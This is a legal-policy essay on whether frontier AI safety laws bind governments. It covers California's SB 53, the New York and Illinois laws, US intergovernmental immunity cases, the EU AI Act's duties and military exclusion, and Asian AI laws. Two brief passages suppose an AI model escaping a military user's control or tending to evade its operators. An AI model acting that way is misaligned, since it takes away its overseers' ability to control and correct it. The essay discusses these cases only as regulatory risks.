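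*Return Mail* governs acts of Congress. California's courts have a similar rule with a qualification, which Justice Corrigan restated for the state's supreme court in *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024). General words in a statute exclude government agencies only if including them would infringe sovereign powers. Clear signs of legislative intent override both the rule and the qualification. In *Stone*, two hospital workers sued a public hospital authority over missed meal and rest breaks. The court found enough signs in the labour laws that legislators had meant to exempt public employers, so it did not need to decide whether requiring the breaks would infringe sovereign powers.

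The California Supreme Court's *Wells v. One2One Learning*, from 2006, is closer to the AI case because it involved both public bodies and private operators doing public work. The court held that school districts were not "persons" who could be liable under a state law against false claims for public money, partly because the law defined "person" using only words commonly used for private bodies, and partly because legislators had deleted the state, counties and districts from an early draft. It held that charter schools and the non-profits that ran them were "persons", although California law treated charter schools as part of the public school system.

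If the University of California trained a frontier model, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether SB 53 applied to it. Legislators seem to have had private developers in mind, since the act refers to developers' trade secrets, makes the government the recipient of incident reports, and names the university and other public institutions in its plans for a public computing cluster. On the other hand, having to publish a transparency report probably would not infringe the state's sovereign powers. SB 53 also omits the "nongovernmental" definition that appeared in SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that New York and Illinois later used. But leaving out language from a different bill is weaker evidence than the deletion in *Wells*.

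Legislators can include public bodies in a law by saying so explicitly. *Wells* mentions a section of California's water code in which "person" includes cities, counties, the state and the United States. A similar sentence in SB 53 would make clear that the law covers California's own agencies, and federal law would not prevent the state from adding one.

Courts in Commonwealth countries similarly presume that statutes do not bind the Crown, the legal name for the state's executive. In *Black* (2017), a prisoner argued that the statutory ban on smoking in enclosed public places applied in a state-run English prison. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a statute binds the Crown only through express words or necessary implication. Parliament had expressly bound the Crown elsewhere in the same act. The judges accepted that binding the Crown might have been better policy, but did not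 consider that a sufficient reason to read the ban as binding it.

In *Bropho v. Western Australia* (1990), Australia's High Court had loosened the rule. Robert Bropho, an Aboriginal man, wanted to stop a state development corporation from damaging a sacred site in Perth. A heritage statute made such damage an offence but didn't mention the Crown. The court held that the statute covered the corporation's employees and agents, because most land in Western Australia belonged to the Crown and the law would otherwise have protected very little. The judges said the strength of the presumption should depend on the statute and its subject.

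*Bropho* would help less with frontier AI today, because private companies train most frontier models and a law that leaves out the government still covers those. If state laboratories became major developers, there would be a much stronger argument that a law without them achieves little.

### Why a state cannot regulate a federal laboratory

A clearer definition would help only with a state's own agencies, because intergovernmental immunity still protects federal ones. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a postal driver who had driven a government truck without a Maryland licence. Maryland could not decide who was qualified to deliver the federal mail, even though it could reasonably want competent drivers on its roads.

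The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *United States v. Washington* (2022). The Hanford site in Washington State once made material for nuclear weapons, and thousands of people now work on cleaning it up. A 2018 state law presumed that some of their illnesses came from the work, which made it easier to claim compensation, but it covered only people working for the United States, directly or through contractors. The federal government sued and won. Justice Breyer wrote that the Constitution generally protects it from "state laws that directly regulate or discriminate against it" (quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform). Congress had let states apply their compensation laws on federal land, but the Court found that this permission did not extend to a law that singled out federal contract workers, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*.

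A state AI law could fail for either of Breyer's reasons. A law written only for national laboratories and their contractors would discriminate, as the Hanford law did. A law that covers every developer wouldn't discriminate, but it would directly regulate the federal government if it told the Energy Department how to test or disclose its own models.

The federal government's protection from state regulation can still apply when it hires a contractor. *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller*, a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a federally owned, privately run plant in Ohio that made nuclear fuel for the Navy. The Court explained that such plants are shielded from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly authorises it. It still let Ohio order extra compensation for a worker whose injury resulted from a breach of a state safety rule, because Congress had authorised state compensation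 laws.

The protection can also apply to property the federal government does not own. In *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down a California law that set special clean-up rules for a former rocket and reactor test site near Los Angeles. Boeing owned most of the land, but the federal government was responsible for much of the contamination and was directing its own clean-up.

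Congress can consent to state regulation of federal agencies, as it has in some environmental laws, but it has not done so for frontier AI. States therefore cannot apply their frontier AI laws to federal agencies. They could cover their own agencies, but have chosen to leave them out, or at least not to name them, and could change that next session.

### The exclusion of lawful federal activity

Under all three laws, catastrophic risk also excludes a foreseeable and material risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The phrase is in the enacted Illinois text, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definition is virtually identical to the other two. The exclusion has an effect even if states can't regulate the federal government, because the definition determines which risks a company must assess, manage and report.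 It mainly relieves companies that sell to federal agencies.

The exclusion's history fits that reading. *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The remaining opponents were business groups. New York and Illinois then adopted the definition, including the exclusion, although Illinois restored the audits.

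Even without the exclusion, much of what armies do would fall outside the definition. An officer who uses a model to help plan a lawful airstrike has not let the model act without oversight, and a lawful strike is not murder. The exclusion matters more for weapons research and cyber operations. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and a model that helped its physicists would be giving the kind of expert assistance the definition describes. A military AI agent that broke into a foreign network by itself would be committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company supplying either model can leave such risks out of its assessments if the government is acting lawfully.

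The words "federal" and "lawful" limit the phrase. It does not cover a state police force, a city or a foreign government, because none of these is federal. A company must also still assess risks from illegal federal activity, although it may struggle to predict that activity. A state attorney general who relied on the word "lawful" would have to persuade a court that the federal government had broken the law.

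It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that escapes the control of a military user. The government's decision to run the model was lawful, but the escape was not something the government did. The natural reading is that the risk of escape still counts, because otherwise the definition would exclude any loss of control that began on a federal computer. No court has yet had to decide the question.

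### One laboratory, three arrangements

Suppose the Energy Department trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a laboratory that federal employees run, and only the laboratory's staff use it. That is twice the computing threshold, so the model is a frontier model. In New York and Illinois the department is not a "person", so those states' laws would not apply to it. In California it might count as one. But the department has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it would not be a large developer and would not have to produce a safety framework or summaries of internal risks. It also would not have to publish a transparency report, because keeping the model to itself does not count as deploying it.

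The remaining duties would be those California places on every frontier developer, whatever its size. The department would have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, tell its safety staff about their right to report dangers, and not retaliate against those who do. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not remove the whole reporting duty, because a theft of weights that causes a death counts as an incident whether or not the risk was "catastrophic". Intergovernmental immunity would remove all of these duties, because California can't order a federal department to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services or tell it how to treat its staff.

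Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A private company that runs a laboratory and trains the same model there is plainly a "person" in New York and Illinois, and probably one in California by analogy with the charter schools in *Wells*. Whether it is a large developer depends on what counts as its revenue. Such contracts generally pay the contractor its costs plus a fixed fee, as Justice Blackmun explained in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982). A contractor might spend $3 billion of federal money in a year and earn a fee of $40 million. It exceeds the $500 million threshold if the reimbursed costs count as revenue, but not if only the fee does, unless its affiliates' revenues make up the difference. Honeywell, for example, took over Sandia in 2017 through a subsidiary, and the parent's revenues were far above $500 million.

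Whether the contractor owes a transparency report depends on whether handing the model to the department counts as making it available to a third party or as delivering the government's own property.

The contractor could then rely on *Goodyear*. A state that required it to adopt and follow a safety framework would be telling it how to run a federal facility. The state could respond that its law applies to every developer and that the duty to publish a document barely affects the government's work. It could also cite *United States v. New Mexico*, in which the Court let the state tax laboratory contractors because they were separate enough from the government. This argument seems better for incident reports than for safety frameworks, which affect how the laboratory does its work. But a tax doesn't control what a contractor does, so *Goodyear* is the more direct precedent. Lawrence Berkeley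 National Laboratory would be a harder case still, because its contractor is the University of California, which is part of the state.

The last arrangement is the most common. A company with revenues of several billion dollars trains the model and sells it to the military. The company is a person and a large frontier developer, and the military is a third party, so the sale is a deployment. The company must therefore publish a transparency report on its website, even if the military is the only customer. It may redact what national security requires, but must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as national security allows. California's duties, unlike those of the other two states, also do not apply where they "strictly" conflict with the company's federal contract. A contract that forbade the company to disclose faults in a classified system could therefore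 override the California duty to report them. In New York, the company would instead need to rely on a conflict with federal law, such as the rules on classified information.

Incident reporting is likely to be the weakest point. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident. If the model runs on a secret network and the company can't see what happens there, it may never discover one, and these laws don't require the military to tell the company. The company must take care over the model it sells, but once the military has the model, people outside the federal government may have no way to find out how it behaves.

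### The federal government as tester

Congress could bind federal agencies, since intergovernmental immunity protects them only from the states. The executive branch has instead focused on testing models built by others. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is the basis for the voluntary previews of companies' models.

The order is compatible with the state laws, which don't count lending a model mainly for evaluation as deployment. A company can therefore give the government early access without having to issue a transparency report. But if officials began using the preview mainly for their own work, that would arguably count as deployment.

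State law could also make a voluntary federal standard binding. California may accept a federal guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. Illinois would accept only a federal document that also required independent audits. The White House had still not published its testing framework in September 2026, so outsiders could not judge whether it would meet either state's conditions. Even if it did, it would bind only the companies that chose to follow it.

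The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would replace voluntary testing with a mandatory programme for advanced models, run by the Energy Department. The department would then test companies' models while training its own under the Genesis Mission. Under *Return Mail*, a duty on any "person" who deploys an advanced model would presumably not cover the department's models. Congress could change this by adding a sentence that includes federal agencies. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

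An earlier bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have bound federal agencies more directly, though as buyers and users of AI rather than as developers. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced it in 2024, and it would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI systems before buying or using them. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it expired without a vote of the full Senate.

### A threshold that companies can also avoid

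Companies may also be moving out of the state laws' scope. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company that has trained one model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for models above the threshold. It may voluntarily publish just as much about smaller models.

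With the same improvements in training, a public laboratory could build a leading model using fewer than 10^26 operations. The laws would then not cover the laboratory, even if a legislature redefined "person" to include every agency and Congress waived the federal government's immunity. Amending the definition of a developer would therefore achieve little unless the definition of a frontier model also changed.

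California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can adopt the changes, because the amendments that narrowed the bill also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The department could propose adding public bodies to the definition of a frontier developer, but its instructions are to make sure that definition covers developers at the frontier, without mentioning whether they are public or private.

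## How European and Asian AI laws treat the state

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes public bodies in its definitions, whereas California's SB 53 leaves judges to decide whether it covers them. A *provider*, roughly the act's word for a developer, can be an individual, a company or a "public authority, agency or other body". A provider builds or commissions an AI system or model and then supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The definition of a deployer starts with the same list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* sets out. A ministry that commissions software to assess benefit claims and runs it under its own name is a provider, and a town council that uses the software is a deployer. The EU's own institutions can also be providers or deployers.

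Much of the EU AI Act regulates AI by what people use it for, though general-purpose models have separate rules. The act bans a few practices and attaches detailed duties to *high-risk* uses, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. It also includes welfare decisions, policing, asylum claims and help for judges, which are mostly or entirely the work of the state.

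### Where public bodies owe more than companies

Some of the bans in the EU's AI Act apply equally to public and private bodies. For example, neither a ministry nor a landlord may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated matter. Other bans mainly affect the police, who may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile, or to scan faces in public places in real time. Police may still scan faces to find missing people, trace suspects in certain serious crimes, or prevent terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, but national law must allow the scan and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it first. The ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers' faces, although data protection law restricts what the shop can do.

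*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The second ban does not apply where national law provides a defence, and the preamble gives the example of authorities that produce such material to investigate crimes.

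Article 27 goes further in separating public bodies from companies. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. It has to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee the system
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

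Under the EU AI Act, a public body that plans to use a high-risk AI system must generally first assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Private deployers must do this assessment only if they provide public services, or if they use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys software to screen job applicants must therefore do the assessment, but a supermarket that buys the same software need not.

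The assessment is a limited safeguard because the public body assesses itself, does not need the regulator's approval, and may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. Since July 2026 it may also refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the relevant parts. Much of the duty's value will depend on whether regulators read what they receive.

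Providers must enter most high-risk AI systems in an EU database, whoever their customers are. *Article 49*, as published by the European Commission, also requires public bodies to register their use of such systems. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that other deployers must register only if they act for a public body. A resident could therefore look up whether the council uses AI to screen job applicants, but not whether a supermarket does.

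The entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries also contain less, because the police need not include the summary of their rights assessment that most public bodies must provide. The act therefore requires much less openness from a police force than from a council, although it requires more from a council than from a supermarket.

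### Fines on public bodies, and when the duties begin

Companies face much larger fines than public bodies do under the EU AI Act. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and breaches of most other duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for smaller firms. Article 99(8) leaves each member state to decide "to what extent" regulators may fine its public bodies.

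Germany decided that regulators may not fine public bodies under the EU's AI Act. *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons' account of the statute that took effect in July, points out that this may conflict with the act. The EU's data protection regulation lets member states decide whether and to what extent regulators may fine public bodies. The AI Act mentions only the extent, so a member state could arguably set the fines low but not abolish them, though a government could respond that setting them at zero is also a decision about their extent.

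The AI Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 27, which requires the rights assessment, so Germany added one of up to €50,000. German regulators cannot fine public bodies, so the fine can apply only to the banks, insurers and private service providers that also owe the assessment. A German city council that skips the assessment risks no fine, although the duty mainly concerns public bodies. Regulators can still inspect the council's system.

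The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions. The maximum is €1.5 million for breaking a ban and €750,000 for other breaches, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 100*. These amounts are about a twentieth of the fixed-sum maximums for companies. The money goes into the EU's general budget, which also funds the institutions, and a fine must not affect an institution's "effective operation". Such a fine seems unlikely to deter anyone financially, though it would put a breach on record.

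Most of the duties on public bodies have not taken effect yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Fines on EU institutions, and duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| The two bans added in 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
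| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as welfare and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The rule in the last row is also stricter for the state. If a system was on the market before the high-risk duties begin, a private firm can keep using it indefinitely without meeting them, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it has not changed. The EU's large border and migration databases, which are also public, have until the end of 2030.

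It is less clear when the registration duty took effect. The amendments did not postpone Article 49, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But they postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk, and registration of use is compulsory only for those systems. A council that waited until December 2027 to register would have a good argument that it had nothing to register before then.

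### The military and national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the clause, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

The word "exclusively" ties the exclusion to a purpose, so a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. If it used AI to screen applicants for civilian accounting jobs, the act would probably apply, because hiring an accountant does not seem to be an exclusively military purpose. The phrase "in so far" allows the act to cover some uses of a system but not others, depending on what each user does with it.

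The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exclusion to private parties. A company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is exempt along with the agency. The American state laws, by contrast, cover a developer that sells to the military.

AI systems often move between military and civilian use. Recital 24 in the preamble to the EU AI Act explains what should happen when they do, and the table lists the possible cases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

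| Situation | Does the act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm sells a system only for military use | No | Nobody |
| The army's system goes to the police, or the army uses it for humanitarian work | Yes, for that use, even if it is temporary | Whoever uses it for the new purpose |
| A firm sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes | The provider, but military users remain free to use it as they wish |
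| The army adopts a civilian system for military purposes | Not for that use | Nobody, for that use |

The case in the second row could cause the most trouble. Suppose an army lends the police a system that tracks people across drone footage, to monitor a large demonstration. The police must make sure the system complies with the act, but its manufacturer never had to write the technical documentation or carry out the tests that the act requires for civilian systems. A police force would struggle to do that work itself, especially if it borrows the system for only a few days.

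Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. The recital mostly agrees with Article 2(3), since a system sold for two purposes is not sold "exclusively" for either.

### The four users under EU law

These rules apply unevenly when a company licenses identical copies of a model to an insurer, a welfare office, a police force and an army. The company can't use the military exclusion to avoid its own duties, because three of its four customers are civilian. Those duties depend largely on the purposes for which it offers the product.

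An insurer that uses AI to check claims would probably have few duties under the EU AI Act, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling. A welfare office that uses AI to check claims would have more, because the annex includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The office must assess the effects on claimants' rights, register its use and assign trained people to oversee the system. If it bought a general-purpose product and turned it into a fraud detector, it could also become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's heavier duties, including testing.

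Police use is harder to classify. The high-risk list covers profiling in criminal investigations, but a program that only compares the spelling of names may not count as profiling. If it doesn't, the police could arrest the wrong person because of a faulty match without having had to meet any of the high-risk duties. A system that identified suspects by their faces in recorded video would be high-risk.

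The duties are stricter for the welfare office than for the insurer, in line with the harm each could do. It is uncertain what duties the police have, and the army has none, although it could do the most harm.

The exclusion also affects the other three users. A welfare office that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the regulator. Police using a high-risk system must do the same, though they may withhold sensitive operational data. But the act doesn't require the army to warn anyone if it is the first to notice that the model confuses people whose names have several spellings.

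### Systems and models

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", but the act distinguishes systems from models. Training produces a model, and a system is a product built around one, such as a chatbot with its interface and instructions. Two other paragraphs of Article 2, both about research, exclude "AI systems or AI models". Because those paragraphs mention both, it is reasonable to think that the drafters deliberately left models out of the military exclusion.

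On that reading, a company that trains a model and sells it to a European defence ministry must meet the act's duties for general-purpose models, whatever the ministry does with the model. The act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

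The opposite reading relies on the opening of Article 2(3), under which the act must not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. A government could argue that sending the Commission an evaluation of a secret military model would affect those powers. The reasons Recital 24 gives for the national security exclusion, such as the special needs of that work, apply to models at least as well as to the systems that use them.

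Who is right hardly matters for most commercial models, because their developers also sell to civilians and owe the duties anyway. The question is harder for a model that a company trains only for armed forces. The wording favours covering such a model, but a court might hesitate to conclude that legislators exempted a targeting system while regulating the model inside it.

A government that trains a model for its own use may fall outside the model rules, which apply to whoever places a model on the market, meaning supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A defence laboratory that keeps its model in-house is therefore not covered. A civilian ministry is more likely to be. According to the act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market, unless the use is purely internal,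 is not essential to serving outsiders and does not affect people's rights. A welfare ministry that trained a model to decide claims would not qualify for that exception.

The act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A European equivalent of the Genesis Mission that trained a model only to help scientists design enzymes could be exempt, even if the model would be dangerous if misused. The exclusion also covers private researchers, but it helps companies less because they usually want to sell what they train. So although the act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, a public laboratory could train a frontier model for its own scientists and have almost as few obligations as an American one.

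### Foreign authorities

The act covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use their systems' output. Without an exception, an American police agency that sent German police the results of an AI search might have to comply.

Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they have adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The European authorities that supervise the police and the courts are supposed to check those safeguards. Police in a member state such as Germany would remain responsible for how they used the results.

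The EU AI Act's exemption for foreign police and judicial cooperation does not cover a foreign tax office or health ministry, or any foreign agency working outside a cooperation agreement. Article 2(3) separately exempts intelligence sharing by excluding foreign systems whose output people in the EU use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the exemption for police cooperation, it does not require adequate safeguards.

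### Whether the exclusion departs from EU case law

In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in two cases on surveillance and national security. In *Privacy International*, British law had allowed ministers to order telecom companies to hand data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies in bulk. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French law required companies to retain such data about all their users. The governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court held that EU privacy law still applied because the governments had imposed duties on private companies. That law did not cover what a state did without involving such companies.

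Legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) departs from this case law by exempting public and private entities alike. Member states had earlier tried to put nearly the same wording into a proposed privacy regulation. Vogiatzoglou considers the rulings part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, so the Court could narrow the exemption.

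In Recital 24, the legislators again rely on Article 4(2). The Court held in 2020 that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, but those rulings interpreted a directive that regulated telecom companies. The legislators have a stronger argument in the wording of Article 2(3), which is drafted much like an older directive. Under that directive, the Court reached a different result in a 2006 case about airline passenger data, even though private airlines supplied the data. The Court explained in 2020 that the older directive had excluded security matters in general, whoever handled the data.

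The rulings limit how far a member state can escape existing EU rules, but they do not seem to oblige the EU to write safety rules for military contractors. On this point, the claim that the exclusion contradicts the case law looks weaker than critics of the exclusion suggest.

More importantly, the case law establishes that other EU laws continue to apply. EU privacy law still applies when an intelligence agency orders a telecom company to supply data for its AI system, even though the system is outside the AI Act. The Court has also defined threats to national security as those that could seriously destabilise a country or endanger its people, such as terrorism, and that are more serious and specific than the general risk of crime or unrest. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to areas such as border management, and a court could use this definition to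 prevent this.

The definition is hard to apply in advance, as Verfassungsblog points out. A provider must decide whether the act covers a system before selling it, but whether a threat concerns national security or ordinary public security may depend on how serious and immediate it is when the agency uses the system. Vogiatzoglou expects firms that supply both national security and public security agencies to need a compliant and a non-compliant version of a product. A firm could instead sell everyone the compliant version, since the act lets intelligence agencies use compliant systems too. That would often be cheaper, unless compliance made the product worse for secret work.

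### A treaty that starts with the state

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that is stricter on governments than on private companies. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, requires each party to apply its principles to public authorities. For private companies, a party may either apply the same principles or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen and may change its choice at any time. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the other measures may be voluntary.

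This was a compromise. The United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer along with countries such as Canada and Japan, wanted a treaty that bound only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. California, New York and Illinois later took the opposite approach to the American negotiators, enacting laws that put duties on companies and hardly any on governments. A possible reason for the difference is that human rights treaties traditionally bind governments, whereas these state laws grew out of worries about a few large developers.

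The convention defines a public authority broadly, to include every level of government, independent public bodies, and private persons when they exercise official authority. The stricter rule also covers private actors who work for a public authority under a contract. This approach would clearly have covered the software companies behind Michigan's MiDAS system, whereas the claimants in *Cahoo* had to argue that those companies counted as the state.

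The treaty's obligations are much looser than the AI Act's. They consist of general principles, such as transparency, accountability and respect for privacy, and a duty to have some process for managing risk. A country may "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can rely on laws it already has, and administrative guidance may be enough. The treaty creates no new human rights obligations. A government could be fully within its scope and change very little. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe, to enter into force.

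The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence because the organisation's 1949 statute puts defence outside its remit. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights treaties. The explanatory report states that any interference with human rights needs a basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate where those treaties require it. The convention still covers ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems when their purpose is unrelated to national security.

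Neither the AI Act nor the convention covers an army's AI, for partly different reasons. Recital 24 justifies the EU exclusion on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. That may be right about the conduct of war, but the law of war has no equivalent of the AI Act's registers, incident reports and market surveillance authorities.

### South Korea, Japan and China

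South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It exempts AI that is solely for national defence or national security. Its duties otherwise fall on "AI business operators", which include both companies and state bodies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An agency that only uses AI software as a tool for its own staff might count as a user, with few duties or none. The act's category of high-impact AI includes systems that decide who qualifies for public services.

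When agencies buy a product that uses high-impact AI, the Korean law also requires them to give priority to one whose effects on fundamental rights have already been assessed. Under Article 27 of the EU act, the agency would have to do the assessment itself. The Korean rule puts that work on the supplier, which knows the product best but may not know much about the people a particular agency serves.

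Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 requires the national government to draw up a basic plan for AI and local governments to develop their own policies. Businesses must cooperate with these policies, but the act sets no penalties for those that refuse. The act treats the state and companies fairly equally, mostly because it requires little of either. For the same reason, an exemption for the armed forces would serve little purpose.

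China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. This exempts internal chatbots at ministries and banks, and would exempt most military uses. The definition of a provider covers organisations and individuals, and does not exclude a city government that offers a chatbot to its residents.

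China's AI rules are an awkward model for binding the state. Providers must ensure their services uphold "core socialist values" and do not generate content that incites subversion. These duties protect the government from AI at least as much as they protect people, and the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is part of the party-state.

Outside the EU, the United States and China, binding duties on developers are rare, whether the developer is public or private. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, looking for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three subjects,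 but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

In most of these places, holding governments to the same duties as developers would therefore add little. The duties that Schwab and colleagues found fall mostly on deployers, buyers, platforms and firms that already had a regulator. Governments deploy and buy a great deal of AI, so a legislature there could bind its own agencies by widening rules on use and procurement, without first regulating the companies that train models.

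## The case for binding governments, equally or more strictly

People who want AI safety obligations to bind governments make two main arguments. The first is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it, so a ministry should owe the same duties as a company. The second is that governments have armies, police forces and surveillance powers that companies lack, so their duties should be heavier. The arguments are compatible but support different laws. The first would justify applying something like California's SB 53 to a national laboratory. If the second is right, such a law would fail to address most of what makes government AI dangerous.

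### The same model under a different owner

The argument that stolen weights are equally dangerous no matter who they were stolen from also applies to loss of control. If a model tends to evade its operators' control, there is no obvious reason it would do so less on a government's computers. Legislators who think these dangers justify a duty on companies therefore need a further reason to exempt a public laboratory.

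Exempting governments may also shift risky work to places the rules don't cover. If testing and disclosure take time and public laboratories don't have to do either, a government in a hurry has a reason to train its models there, and a company has a reason to do its most sensitive work under a government contract. The American frontier AI laws are too new to show whether this will happen, and a company that wants to sell a model widely would gain little from developing it under such a contract.

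In practice, the danger differs somewhat between governments and companies. Model weights may be safer on a classified network than at a company, but a weapons laboratory may train its models on secrets that no company holds. Such differences are reasons to adjust a duty, and some are reasons to make it stricter for governments.

In Europe, civil society groups made a version of this argument against the AI Act's exclusion for military and national security systems. The European Commission's draft had excluded only military systems, and a 2021 compromise text among the member states added national security. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and endorsed by seven other groups, opposed the addition. ECNL pointed out that the act's requirements were very basic and mostly meant that a system should be accurate, robust and secure, and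 work as specified. An intelligence agency presumably wants these things too. ECNL warned that an exemption could put unreliable systems where mistakes matter most.

ECNL had also argued, like Vogiatzoglou, that it is hard to know in advance whether a system will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, NSO Group's spyware, which was nominally for national security but which governments allegedly also used for ordinary law enforcement, with human rights violations around the world. ECNL warned that a government could likewise "recycle" a banned system, such as live face scanning, by invoking national security.

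ECNL's amendment would still have exempted military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy from the obligations placed on companies. It would have replaced the blanket exclusion for national security with a requirement that governments show each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate. The legislators kept the broad exclusion.

Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, two American civil liberties lawyers, took a similar position in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, published in December 2023. President Biden had just ordered federal agencies to make their use of AI fair and effective, but the order and a draft policy largely exempted national security work, including much of what the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do inside the United States. Patel and Toomey called this "two-tiered approach" a mistake. They wanted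 the same baseline for every agency:

- independent evaluation, and tests in real conditions
- steps to reduce harms such as discrimination
- staff training and consultation with those affected
- some way for people to seek redress

National security agencies could depart from the baseline only openly and where a specific need justified it. This seems the most workable version of equal duties because it makes the agency defend each exception. It also avoids assuming that security agencies already know what works. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a Senate forum, Patel (2023) reported "scant publicly available evidence" that many of the agencies' AI tools were effective.

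ECNL, Patel and Toomey were mainly worried about surveillance and discrimination. Their baseline extends naturally to duties to test a frontier model or guard its weights, but the danger of the model itself has to justify those duties.

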